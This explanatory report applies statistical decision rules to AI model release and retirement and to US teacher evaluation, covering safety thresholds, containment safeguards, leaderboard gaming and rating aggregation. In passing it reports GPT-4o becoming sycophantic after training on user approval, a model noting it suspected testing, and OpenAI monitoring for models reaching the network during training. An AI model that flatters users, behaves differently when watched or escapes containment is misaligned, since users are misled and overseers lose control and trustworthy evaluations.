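Suppose L and G are equal and the probability of improvement is 76 percent, as before. A switching cost of 0.4 times the gain raises the required probability to 70 percent, so replacing the old model is still worthwhile. With a switching cost of 0.6 times the gain, the required probability rises to 80 percent, so the company should keep the old model. If switching costs as much as the possible gain, no test result can justify replacing the old model.

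The provider makes the decision, but customers bear much of S, so a provider that counts only its own costs will retire models too readily from its customers' point of view. But the provider also pays for the computing power and staff that keep an old model running, so it may have good reason to retire a model even if it scores as well as its successor. The formula can include this by adding the saving to the benefit of retirement.

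The loss, L, also depends on whether the provider keeps the old model's weights. If it does, L covers only the period before the provider restores the model. Deleting the weights makes the loss permanent. Storing them is cheap compared with training the model again, so a provider that keeps a copy can retire a model on weaker evidence. The copy helps customers less if they have already rewritten their software, because they would have to pay to switch a second time.

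### Safety thresholds

When a release decision depends on whether a model is dangerous, its rank is irrelevant, because the tenth-best model in the world may be able to help someone build a weapon, and even the best may be unable to.

The formula still applies, but the action is now to add safeguards or hold the model back. A false positive means taking these measures for a model that doesn't need them, at a cost C. A false negative means releasing a dangerous model without them, with harm H. Safeguards are worthwhile when the probability that the model is over the line exceeds

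C / (C + H)

If omitting needed safeguards is 99 times as bad as adding unneeded ones, a probability of danger above 1 percent is enough to justify them. Suppose the danger threshold on an evaluation is 50 points, and a model scores 40 with a standard error of 5. The score is two standard errors below the threshold, which is a statistically significant difference by the usual standard. But there is still about a 2.3 percent chance that the true value is above 50. That is more than 1 percent, so the model should have the safeguards.

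Comparing a score with a threshold also loses the advantage of paired comparisons, because shared error no longer cancels out. In the earlier 500-task example, a threshold decision must allow for the full standard error of 1.8 points, not just the 1.0 point specific to each model. If poor software or unskilled testers hold back every model equally, the ranking may still be right, but all the models will look safer than they are.

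A clear improvement over the previous model does not establish how far the new one is from a fixed capability threshold. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged both for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. It believed the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought this unlikely.

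### Anthropic's biology judgement

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the model before Mythos 5.2, explains that a model reaches CB-2 if it lets a well-resourced team do without the extremely specialised experts a novel weapon would require. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

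Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results. Teams used the model on demanding scientific projects, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another involving rare earths, and graders assessed their reports. Some results pointed towards greater danger:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.
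- In the two projects, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model.

However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also often made errors of judgement, such as citing research that was only loosely relevant and overestimating how new an idea was.

The rise from 8.4 to 15 days shows that Mythos 5.2 improved on an earlier model, but not how close it is to CB-2. The feasibility scores are more relevant to that threshold, though only if somebody knows what score a dangerous model would get. Mowshowitz asks Anthropic to explain what higher numbers would have triggered CB-2. Without that explanation, nobody outside the company can work out how close the result was or how much the noise mattered.

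Sampling error is probably a smaller problem than how the study measured the model. With 13 of 16 participants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57 to 93 percent, but even an exact rate would describe only what participants believed they could have done alone. Teams also reported trouble with the tools around the model, which may have made it look less capable than it is. An attacker with better software might get more out of it.

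Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold, because it improves only modestly on earlier ones. But he isn't convinced that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The judgement about this model can be right even if the method would miss a later dangerous one. The review of Mythos 5.1 found that most of Anthropic's case rested on tests run by people, in which models failed to give expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice. These results are evidence that particular teams did not succeed, and that evidence weakens as users learn to work around the models' failings.

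If H is much larger than C, a developer shouldn't wait until a model has clearly crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has not waited. Anthropic (2026) placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 in June but described the judgement as much less clear than for earlier models. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that the company still introduced protective measures in response to both thresholds. The post proposes warning levels between them, based on whether a model removes particular bottlenecks in making a weapon. The formula gives this some support, because a cheap safeguard is worth adding at a lower probability than an expensive one.

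Safeguards also let a developer avoid an all-or-nothing decision. Anthropic gives the public Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing approved research can apply for Mythos 5.2. This reduces the harm from a false negative without withholding the model from everyone.

The opposite error, rejecting a harmless model, also does harm. Fable 5 originally switched to a less capable model so often that it interfered with ordinary questions about lab results and symptoms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut these switches by about 85 percent in testing. The false positives in this case are harmless requests rather than harmless models, but the trade-off is the same. If the update also makes the filter block fewer dangerous requests, the company has accepted more risk in return for more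 useful answers.

A developer that sets its own thresholds can also change them. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company updated its thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research in August, three months before it released Mythos 5.2. A developer may have good reasons for an update, such as a better understanding of the danger, but anyone who compares judgements made before and after the update needs to check whether the model, the threshold, or both changed.

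### OpenAI's safeguards at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's development into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to outsiders. In the research stage, OpenAI mainly contains the model. Before and during internal use, it tests the model's alignment and watches its behaviour closely. For outside release, it adds protection against large-scale misuse. The model has to pass a review before moving to the next stage.

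These stages fit the formula, though OpenAI doesn't present them that way. A mistake in a sealed research environment is easier to contain than the same mistake in a product with millions of users. L therefore rises at each stage, and the company should ask for stronger evidence each time. For example, it should require stronger evidence to sell a model than to let 50 engineers try it.

OpenAI also treats warnings during training differently from ordinary test results. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training runs have no internet connection, and that the system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the network anyway. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and its output must end within 35 seconds. A false alarm wastes some computing time, while a missed escape could do serious damage, so it makes sense to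 stop first and investigate afterwards.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced stronger safeguards after a security incident and preliminary signs that its forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. If OpenAI had waited for a conclusive result, Astra would have stayed in training under the older protections.

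OpenAI eventually wants to justify such decisions with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration, because new abilities can appear in AI models in ways that are hard to predict. A safety case also reverses the burden of proof in the significance test. Under that test, a teacher keeps the job unless there is strong evidence against them, whereas a developer using a safety case would have to show that further training is safe enough before continuing.

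## What happened when ratings carried consequences

The decision rules above assume that somebody acts on the scores and that the scores mean the same thing once people know what depends on them. American school systems tested both assumptions when they rated teachers. Washington, DC, dismissed low-rated teachers and seems to have benefited, but similar reforms across the country had no measurable effect on average.

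### Washington teachers near the dismissal line

IMPACT, Washington's rating system, gave each teacher a score from 100 to 400. In its first three years, teachers who scored below 175 were dismissed immediately. Those who scored from 175 to 249 ("minimally effective") were dismissed if they didn't reach 250 the following year. Teachers who scored 350 or higher could earn a bonus of up to $25,000, and doing so two years in a row could bring a large permanent raise.

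Dee and Wyckoff (2013), in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, studied these cut-offs with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a line. Teachers who score 249 and 251 are about equally good on average, and noise largely decides which side they land on. But only those who score 249 get a warning, so if the two groups' later careers differ, the warning is the likely cause. Low scorers usually do better the next year simply because their bad luck passes, but this applies equally on both sides of the line, so it can't explain a gap between them.

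Warnings after the first year of IMPACT had no clear effect. After the second year, the district dismissed teachers with two low ratings in a row for the first time, and the threat became believable. Among teachers who got their first warning that summer, Dee and Wyckoff found two effects:

- About 20 percent of teachers just above the line left the district within a year. The warning raised that share by 11 percentage points.
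- Teachers who stayed after a warning scored 12.6 points higher the next year than they otherwise would have. That is 0.27 standard deviations of teachers' scores, or about half of what a new teacher typically gains in three years.

At the upper line, the prospect of a permanent raise increased teachers' scores by 10.9 points (0.24 standard deviations). This estimate is less certain because it shrank and lost statistical significance when the researchers included only teachers close to the line.

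Principals probably knew which of their teachers were under threat and might have rated them generously. But outside observers, who visited many schools, recorded about the same improvement in teaching as the principals did, and the teachers' value-added scores rose too. The design doesn't show whether the warnings led teachers to improve or whether teachers who would have improved anyway were more likely to stay.

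The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a federal service that reviews education research, decided that the working paper did not meet its standards because it gave too little information about who dropped out of the comparison and how similar the two groups were at the start. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the effects were wrong. The journal version, Dee and Wyckoff (2015), reports effects of the same size.

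IMPACT is also limited evidence for value-added ratings, because only about 17 percent of general-education teachers had their own value-added score. For the rest, classroom observations made up 75 percent of the rating. Dee and Wyckoff also review experiments that paid teachers for test results alone, which were mostly disappointing. In Nashville, for example, bonuses of up to $15,000 for maths teachers had no detectable effect on pupils' results.

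Dee and Wyckoff's design works because noise puts equally good teachers on different sides of the line. This implies, though they don't discuss it, that the warned teachers near the line were no worse than the unwarned teachers just across it. The threat may have improved their teaching, but in warning them the district had not picked out the teachers who most needed to improve.

### What happened after low-rated teachers left

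A dismissal helps pupils only if the next teacher is better. Teachers who left Washington's schools in 2011 averaged 255 points in their last year, while the new teachers who started that autumn averaged 281. Some of this gap is probably luck, since many of those who left did so because of a low score.

*Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS* (Adnot, Dee and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem by comparing pupils' achievement in the same school and grade before and after teachers left. When low-rated teachers left, achievement rose by 0.21 standard deviations in maths and 0.14 in reading. When other teachers left, it tended to fall, but not by enough to rule out chance.

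The maths gain is about twice the 0.10 that Staiger and Kane predicted from replacing the bottom quarter of teachers. Washington removed a much smaller group, who were probably weaker on average, so the figures are compatible.

Losing good teachers has the opposite effect. Education Week (2019) reported on a later study of Washington, which found that when highly effective teachers left, their replacements typically had lower ratings, and pupils lost at least two months of learning in reading. James Wyckoff, who worked on much of this research, told the newspaper that removing teachers only works if their replacements are better. Washington had a pool of fairly good applicants, and he doubted that every district did.

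The district later changed the ratings without losing the effect. In 2012–13 it gave value-added less weight and split the "effective" band in two, so that teachers in the lower half also had to improve or eventually leave. When a new state exam arrived, the district dropped individual value-added scores from the ratings for two years. *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?* (Dee, James and Wyckoff, 2019) found that the threat of dismissal still led more low-rated teachers to leave. The evidence that those who stayed improved was somewhat weaker. This suggests that the effect came mainly from believable consequences and not from value-added scores in particular.

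### The state reforms and the Gates-funded districts

Between 2012 and 2017, 44 states put new teacher evaluation systems into practice, in different years. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) used the differences in timing to estimate the effect. Achievement did not rise in states after they started, compared with states that had not yet started or never did. The study rules out average gains larger than 0.017 standard deviations in test scores and 1.2 percentage points in high school graduation and college enrolment.

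This estimate is precise about the reforms' effect, but it is weaker evidence of what acting on ratings can achieve. The 2023 working paper by Bleiberg and colleagues cites Rothstein's simulation, in which dismissing a fifth of second-year teachers raises achievement by 0.018 standard deviations. No state came close to dismissing that many. Nationally, fewer than 1 percent of teachers got an unsatisfactory rating, and formal dismissals for poor performance were rare.

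Even Washington's dismissals would be hard to see in a statewide average. Ratings cost about 4 percent of its teachers their jobs each year. If each replacement raised pupils' scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the average for all pupils would rise in the first year by

0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008 standard deviations

This is less than half of the smallest gain the national study can rule out. The gains from repeated dismissals could add up over several years, but in a state that dismissed only 0.5 percent of its teachers, the first-year gain would be 0.001.

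The result is stronger evidence against another hope behind the reforms, that regular observation and feedback would make most teachers better. Better teaching should have helped pupils in nearly every classroom, and even a small improvement would have shown up in the average.

Bleiberg and colleagues also checked whether stricter designs did better. They counted how many of ten recommended features each state required, such as several observations a year or a link between ratings and tenure. States with seven or more features saw no clear gains either.

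They did find gains, of up to 0.15 standard deviations, in a handful of states and districts that NCTQ had named as exemplary in 2018. But NCTQ had chosen these places partly because their results were improving. Even if reform made no difference anywhere, some places would have improved by luck, and a list of successes drawn up afterwards would include them. The researchers treat this comparison as descriptive. The same caution applies to an earlier version of the study, which, according to The Hechinger Report, found that evaluation worked very well in about six states and that performance fell in about six others.

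The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation helped pay for a more intensive attempt in three school districts and four charter school organisations. The seven sites agreed to measure teaching carefully and to use the results in hiring, training, pay and dismissal. From 2009 to 2016 they spent $597 million, of which $237 million came from the foundation. *Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) summarises the evaluation by the RAND Corporation and the American Institutes for Research, which found that pupils did about as well as those in similar schools elsewhere. High school English improved in Pittsburgh and the charter schools, but maths in grades 3 to 8 got worse in the charter schools.

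Low-rated teachers became more likely to leave the Gates-funded sites, as in Washington. But very few teachers received low ratings, and highly rated teachers were no more likely to stay than before. Three of the four states also introduced evaluations with consequences during the same years, so many of the comparison schools were going through similar changes. The study therefore measured what the programme added to the state reforms, not what it would have achieved alone.

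### Why Washington's results differ from the average

Part of the difference is in what the studies measured. Dee and Wyckoff's 0.27 is in standard deviations of teachers' ratings, for teachers near one cut-off. Bleiberg and colleagues' 0.017 is in standard deviations of pupils' test scores, averaged over whole states. The two numbers can't be compared directly. The policies also differed a good deal:

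| | Washington | State reforms | Gates-funded sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ratings | 15% below "effective" in 2011–12 | Under 1% "unsatisfactory" | 1–2% "ineffective" at most sites by the end |
| Dismissals for poor ratings | 3.8% a year | Rare | About 1% in 2015–16 |
| Observers | Principals and outside experts | Mostly principals | Principals and other administrators |
| Extra pay | Large bonuses and raises | Often small, where offered | Varied by site |

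Pay may matter because the threat of dismissal makes a job less attractive. Teachers in Washington, D.C. got a new contract with large raises around the time IMPACT began. Nationally, Bleiberg and colleagues found that the reforms left fewer teachers satisfied with their jobs or confident of keeping them, with no sign that pay rose to compensate. This fits Rothstein's argument that dismissing more teachers works only if salaries rise too.

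Many districts also lacked the staff to do what Washington did. Principals observed classes in subjects they knew little about, and the paperwork often took priority over useful feedback. Teachers' unions challenged the new systems in more than a dozen states, and some state governments amended their laws to win federal money but changed little in schools.

No study has properly tested any of these explanations, because none assigned such features to states at random. Washington may also have been an unusually favourable place to start, because its mayor controlled the schools and the city attracted plenty of applicants. Another district could copy the ratings and the cut-offs and still get no benefit if it couldn't find better teachers.

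### The Houston ruling

Houston's teachers challenged their ratings in court, arguing that value-added scores had no rational connection with the district's goal of employing effective teachers, that the system was too vague to tell them how to improve, and that they had no way to contest a wrong score. In May 2017 the judge, Stephen Smith, dismissed the first two claims but let the third go forward, according to a news report copied in the AI Incident Database.

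The teachers won because the scoring method was secret, not because the scores were noisy. The law required only a rational link between the scores and the goal, which noisy scores can have. Smith noted that not even the district could see SAS's method or source code. Someone could therefore lose a job over a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code that nobody was able to find. Known mistakes were also difficult to correct, because teachers' scores depended on one another and a recalculation could change everybody's.

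The two sides settled in October 2017. According to the union's announcement, reprinted in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on their value-added scores as long as the teachers had no independent way to test or challenge those scores.

A teacher with access to the data might have discovered that the district had counted another teacher's pupils. But access would not have protected teachers from correctly calculated scores that were too low because of an unlucky year.

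The ruling is based on people's constitutional rights, which models don't have, so it doesn't apply directly to decisions about AI. Developers can still have similar complaints, as Motif did about the experts' marks in the Korean contest.

### How stakes change a measure

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The simplest mechanism is teaching to the test. Suppose a course has 20 topics and the exam always covers the same 12. A class that spreads its time evenly might master 70 percent of the topics and score about 70 percent. If its teacher moves time to the tested topics, the class might master 11 of those 12 but only 2 of the other 8:

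| | Exam score | Share of the whole course mastered |
|---|---|---|
| Time spread evenly | 70% | 70% |
| Time moved to tested topics | 92% | 65% |

The score rises by 22 points while the pupils learn less. A value-added model would attribute the rise to the teacher. More years of data won't reveal the error if the teacher does the same thing every year. If every teacher shifted time in the same way, their ranking might not change much, but some teachers will do it more than others. Courthouse News reported this worry in its coverage of the Houston case, including the complaint that such exams encourage memorising over critical thinking.

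People who give the ratings also respond to the stakes. At the Gates-funded sites, more and more teachers reached the top categories, while pupils' test scores gave little evidence that teaching had improved. Stecher and colleagues suspect that observers had become more generous. Observers have an obvious reason to rate a colleague higher if a low rating could get that colleague fired.

Some people falsify results. In Washington, school leaders manipulated attendance and course credits, or pressed teachers to do so, to meet their schools' targets, and schools let pupils graduate who had not met the requirements. Those figures did not count toward teachers' IMPACT scores. There were also allegations of cheating on the city's tests, though the most prominent concerned the years before IMPACT. During the IMPACT years, outside security firms found serious violations in no more than a dozen classrooms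 a year, and Dee and Wyckoff got practically the same results when they excluded those teachers. The firms may have missed some cheating, but value-added scores affected so few teachers that undetected cheating is unlikely to explain the main findings.

Bleiberg and colleagues repeated their analysis with a national test that states don't use to judge schools. A gain only on state tests would have suggested that teaching to the test or cheating had inflated scores. They found no gain on either test.

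AI developers can similarly improve their ratings by training a model on tasks like those in a benchmark, choosing which results to publish, or letting the answers leak into the training data. A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

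### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A high rank on Chatbot Arena brought a model publicity, so developers had good reason to try to raise their scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, examined how they did it. The researchers combined records from January 2024 to April 2025, covering about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, and found four problems.

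The first was private testing. The site let some providers, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

Testing 27 versions of a model and publishing only the best score can help a developer in two ways. If the versions really differ, the developer learns which one people prefer and users get a better model. If they are all equally good, the best score will still be about two standard errors too high on average because of the winner's curse. Readers can't tell from the published score how much of an advantage is real.

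The second problem was unequal sampling. The site decides how often each model appears, and a model that appears less often has a noisier score. On some days, models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34 percent of contests, about ten times the highest rate for the non-profit developer Allen AI.

The third problem is access to data, which sampling also affects. A provider can learn from the prompts and votes that its models receive. The researchers estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) together received 29.7 percent. When the researchers trained models with the share of Arena data in the training mix increasing from zero to 70 percent, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

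That is a large effect, but it isn't necessarily cheating, since Arena prompts come from real people and a model that learns to answer them may serve those people better. The effect becomes a problem when a buyer whose work differs from those prompts treats the higher rank as a sign of general ability.

The fourth problem was that the site stopped showing some models without telling their providers. The researchers counted 205 such models, while the site officially listed 47 as retired. Nearly two-thirds of the 205 were open-weight or fully open-source.

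Removing models can distort the scores of those that remain. When two models have never been compared directly, the Bradley–Terry model compares them through the opponents they share. If the site retires most of the older models, fewer shared opponents connect the old results with the new ones, and an error in those few connections can move a whole group of models up or down. If no connection is left, the votes contain no information about how the two groups compare. The prompts also change over time, so a retired model's score is based on different prompts from those used to score current models.

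Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the project began when they noticed that one of Cohere's models was appearing less often than its rivals. They disclose this, and that they entered private versions of their own as an experiment. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to check the estimates, but anyone counting the private models and removals in the site's records should get the same numbers.

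"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommended that Chatbot Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and set a public limit on private tests, such as three versions at a time. It also recommended that the site remove open and proprietary models at equal rates, list every removal, and show models more often when their scores are uncertain.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the analysis. It said that any provider could submit models for testing, and that those who chose to submit fewer had not been treated unfairly. It saw no sense in publishing scores for unreleased models the public could not try, though it was open to changing how often it showed each model. Equal access would be fairer to providers, but it wouldn't correct the inflated scores. If every provider published the best of 27 tries, all their scores would be too high, and a newcomer with only one try would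 look worse than it was.

LMArena had already changed its policies once that month, after Meta took second place with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation and then released a different version to the public. When LMArena tested the public version, it came 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. Anyone who had chosen the model for its second-place rank would have received the version that ranked 32nd.

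### Two decisions about GPT-4o

OpenAI has twice reversed a decision about GPT-4o, long the default model in ChatGPT. In April 2025 it released an update that made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong or upset. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). The update had done well on the company's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update. The company later called this the wrong decision.

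The tests that OpenAI used to approve releases failed because none of them measured sycophancy, not because they were noisy. A larger trial would only have shown more precisely that users liked the update, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, so it was partly optimizing for the approval that it then used as evidence. The only evidence relevant to sycophancy was the vague impressions of a few testers.

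The second reversal was of a decision to retire a model. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu for most users. OpenAI had evidence that GPT-5 was better at coding, mathematics and health questions, made fewer factual errors and was less sycophantic. Many users objected strongly, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways.

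Again, more benchmark data would not have helped, because GPT-5's advantage on those tasks was not in serious doubt. The company had given too little weight to users' attachment to the old model's manner and to the disruption of switching without notice. It could have learned about both beforehand by asking users or offering the two models side by side for a few weeks.

Users' approval favoured keeping GPT-4o's behaviour in both April and August, but it deserved different weight each time. In April, approval hid a fault that could harm the people who liked it. The approval in August was partly evidence of a real loss, although some users may have been missing the warmth that can become flattery. A company can't tell the two cases apart from approval ratings alone.

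Because OpenAI still had the older versions, it could undo both decisions within days. It finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. By then it could cite usage data showing that only about 0.1 percent of its hundreds of millions of users, or several hundred thousand people, still chose the model on a given day.

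## Which statistical safeguards help, and what they leave unsolved

By 2014, most American states required districts to rate teachers partly on their pupils' progress, and researchers knew a good deal about the errors in those ratings. Two professional bodies then set out what districts should do before relying on the ratings.

The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) called for a measure of precision with every rating, a discussion of the value-added model's assumptions, and checks on whether the ratings change under another model or test. Most studies attribute only 1 to 14 percent of the variation in pupils' scores to differences between teachers, so the association expected most improvements to come from changes to the school system and urged districts to look at the system as a whole. It added that the low percentage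 doesn't mean teachers have little effect.

They also warned, from experience in quality control, that reacting to random variation can make a system more variable. This could happen with AI models if a company compares two equally good models on new tasks every month and always uses the higher scorer. It would switch in about half the months, and each switch would take staff time and change what customers see without giving them a better model.

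The American Educational Research Association set stricter terms. AERA (2015) listed eight technical requirements and cautioned that most evaluations can't meet them. NEPC's *Just Released*, a post by Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, who contributed to an early draft, quotes them at length. In paraphrase, a district should:

1. Use tests that meet professional standards and measure growth in what teachers actually taught, across the full range of their pupils.
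2. Have separate evidence for each claim it bases on the scores.
3. Use several years of data and enough pupils, and report the uncertainty.
4. Use tests that are comparable over time, and generally not calculate scores across a change of test.
5. Not calculate scores for grades or subjects that lack sound standardised tests, or use substitutes without evidence that they work.
6. Never use the scores alone.
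7. Keep monitoring the system's technical quality and its consequences, including unintended ones.
8. Report the error in every score and rating, estimate how often its cut-offs misclassify people, and justify the weight of each measure.

AERA held that any material departure from this list should rule out using the scores.

Michael Hansen and Dan Goldhaber objected in Brookings' *Response to AERA statement on value-added measures* that few performance measures could meet such a standard. AERA had called classroom observation and peer review promising alternatives without citing evidence. The available evidence suggested that they predicted pupils' test results less well than value-added did, though this comparison favours value-added because it is itself calculated from test results. Hansen and Goldhaber wanted every measure scrutinised in the same way, and thought the final test was whether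 a measure led to better decisions.

Henry Braun, who had managed the external review of AERA's statement, defended it in Big Education Ape's *Brookings’ Critique of AERA Statement on VAMs, and Henry Braun’s Rebuttal* (2015). Braun agreed that a district has to compare its options, but said the statement was meant to discuss value-added scores and that its cautions matched those of other expert bodies. His reply explains the statement's narrow scope, but not why AERA recommended alternatives it hadn't examined in the same way.

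Others thought the requirements were too easy. Elias Walsh of Mathematica, which helped Washington design IMPACT, wrote in *AERA Sets a Low Bar for Teacher Evaluation* (2016) that most value-added models in use already met them. Walsh pointed out that AERA didn't even require ratings to predict future performance. Steven Klees, quoted in NEPC's *VAMs Are Never "Accurate, Reliable, and Valid"*, argued that a district could meet all eight requirements and still rank teachers in the wrong order, because no value-added model includes every factor that affects pupils' scores. Klees's "never" seems too strong for average predictions, which were fairly accurate in the experiments and staff-change studies, but those studies did not rule out large errors in individual ratings.

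AERA and Walsh could disagree about whether districts met the requirements partly because the list sets no minimum number of pupils or minimum reliability. A company that adopts a similar checklist for AI models will have the same problem unless it adds numerical minimums.

The second requirement transfers most directly. *Evaluating the Validity Evidence Surrounding the Use of Value-Added Models* (Amrein-Beardsley, Lavery and colleagues, 2023), a review of 75 articles, explains that a test can be valid only for a particular interpretation or use. A coding benchmark might be good evidence for choosing a programming assistant but poor evidence for choosing a model to answer customers.

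### More years, more pupils, more tasks

Pooling several years of data reduces the luck of any one year. New Mexico pooled up to three years, and the state's *New Mexico Educator Effectiveness System Technical Guide* (2017) gives the formula:

overall score = sum of (pupils in group × group's value-added score) / total pupils

In the guide's example, an English teacher with 86 pupils in five groups has an overall score of 0.47, which is at the 68th percentile. One group of 20 pupils had an unusually high score of 1.23. Without that group, the teacher would be at the 60th percentile. Pooling the groups reduces the effect of any luck in that group's score but doesn't eliminate it.

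Pooling results across years causes delay, because a new teacher has no history and an improving teacher's score still includes old results. As the American Statistical Association pointed out, pooling also doesn't correct the bias that arises when a teacher is assigned the same kinds of students every year.

For AI models the delay is a much bigger problem. Suppose three successive versions of a model have true scores of 70, 73 and 76, and the company tests each on a separate set of 500 tasks, with a standard error of about 2 points. Averaging the three results cuts the standard error to 1.2 points, but the expected average is 73, which is 3 points too low for the current version. Testing only the current version on 1,500 tasks gives about the same standard error without the bias. Fresh tasks and repeated runs can therefore reduce noise in a model's score, as extra years of data do for a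 teacher's. Pooling over time still makes sense for a model whose weights and setup stay fixed, for example when combining several weeks of live results.

A minimum sample size keeps the noisiest scores out of the ranking. New Mexico left achievement out of a teacher's rating when there were results for fewer than ten pupils over three years, and gave more weight to observations and other measures. This protects a teacher from a rating based on six children, but the weight on achievement jumps from zero with nine pupils to 35 percent with ten, although the tenth pupil adds hardly any information. Shrinkage adjusts for small samples more gradually.

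An AI evaluator can require a minimum number of tasks in each category it reports. If a model's true success rate is 80 percent, the standard error is about 13 points with ten tasks and 4 points with 100. If a category has too few tasks, the evaluator should merge it with a similar one or write more tasks rather than drop it, which could hide the work the buyer cares about.

### Building uncertainty into the rating

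A district can report a standard error and then ignore it when it sorts teachers into ratings. For the ratings to account for that error, the district has to adjust the scores before sorting.

Hansen, Lemke and Sorensen (2014), in *Combining Multiple Performance Measures*, simulated this with 500 teachers, repeated 1,000 times. Each had a known career value-added, plus three noisy measures of it: one year's value-added, classroom observations and a pupil survey. The simulated district tried to identify the bottom tenth, which it called "ineffective". In one version it applied the cut-off to the weighted average of the three measures. In another it first shrank the average according to its reliability. The results, converted here into numbers of teachers, were:

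| | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Rated "ineffective" | 50 | 16 |
| Correctly | 23 | 10 |
| Wrongly | 27 | 6 |
| Bottom-tenth teachers missed | 27 | 40 |

The adjustment removes most of the wrongful ratings, but the district now misses 40 of the 50 weakest teachers. Which column is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

The share of teachers rated correctly across all four categories rose only from 61 to 64 percent. That measure is a poor guide because 60 percent of the simulated teachers belonged in the large middle category, so a district could have matched that figure by putting everyone there without measuring anything. An AI evaluator who reports that a release test is "right 95 percent of the time" should also report how often a rule that always approves the model would be right.

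### Random assignment, and other tests and models

Randomly assigning classes to teachers removes sorting bias within a school, but it requires consent from principals and parents and can't remove differences between pupils at different schools. According to the American Statistical Association, teachers' ratings from before such experiments did predict the next year's gains, but the correlations were generally below 0.5. Because the gains were also noisy, these correlations understate how well the ratings reflected lasting differences between teachers.

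AI evaluators need random assignment mainly when they compare models in live use. It is usually best to randomly assign each customer to a single model, so that nobody adapts to one model before trying another. The effective sample size is then closer to the number of customers than to the number of messages.

Random assignment does nothing about a biased measure, such as an AI judge that likes one model's style.

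To check whether a ranking depends on how the models were tested or scored, the evaluator needs a second test or analysis, such as one that uses a different prompt format or a judge from a different developer. The extra cost is modest, but each added analysis gives people another chance to find the answer they want. The company should therefore name its main analysis in advance. The other analyses can be grounds for delaying a release, but not for approving one that the main analysis doesn't support. Even if all the analyses agree, they may share an error, such as relying on a benchmark that contains none of the customer's hardest work.

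### Several kinds of evidence, and the New Mexico ratings

AERA's sixth requirement, never to use the scores alone, has wide support. But somebody has to combine the scores with other measures to reach one decision, and that decision can depend on how they do it.

Hansen and colleagues give the example of a teacher at the 12th percentile on value-added, the 23rd on observations and the 16th on the survey, with weights of 50, 35 and 15 percent. Districts commonly combined such scores in one of three ways:

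| Method | Working | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Average the scores, then apply the cut-off | The weighted average falls at the 8th percentile | Ineffective |
| Rate each measure from 1 to 4, average, then round | 0.5 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.15 × 2 = 2.4, rounded to 2 | Marginally effective |
| Rate each measure, then combine and round in two steps | Observations and survey: 2.7, rounded to 3. With value-added: 2.5, rounded to 3 | Effective |

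Most teachers' ratings depended much less on the method. But each rounding loses information, and rounding halves up also raises ratings. In the simulation, the two-step method rated only about 1 percent of teachers "ineffective" instead of 10 percent. Companies make the same mistake when they turn each test result into a red, amber or green light and then count the lights. Combining the scores first and applying the cut-off once is better, except for requirements that a model must meet regardless of its other strengths.

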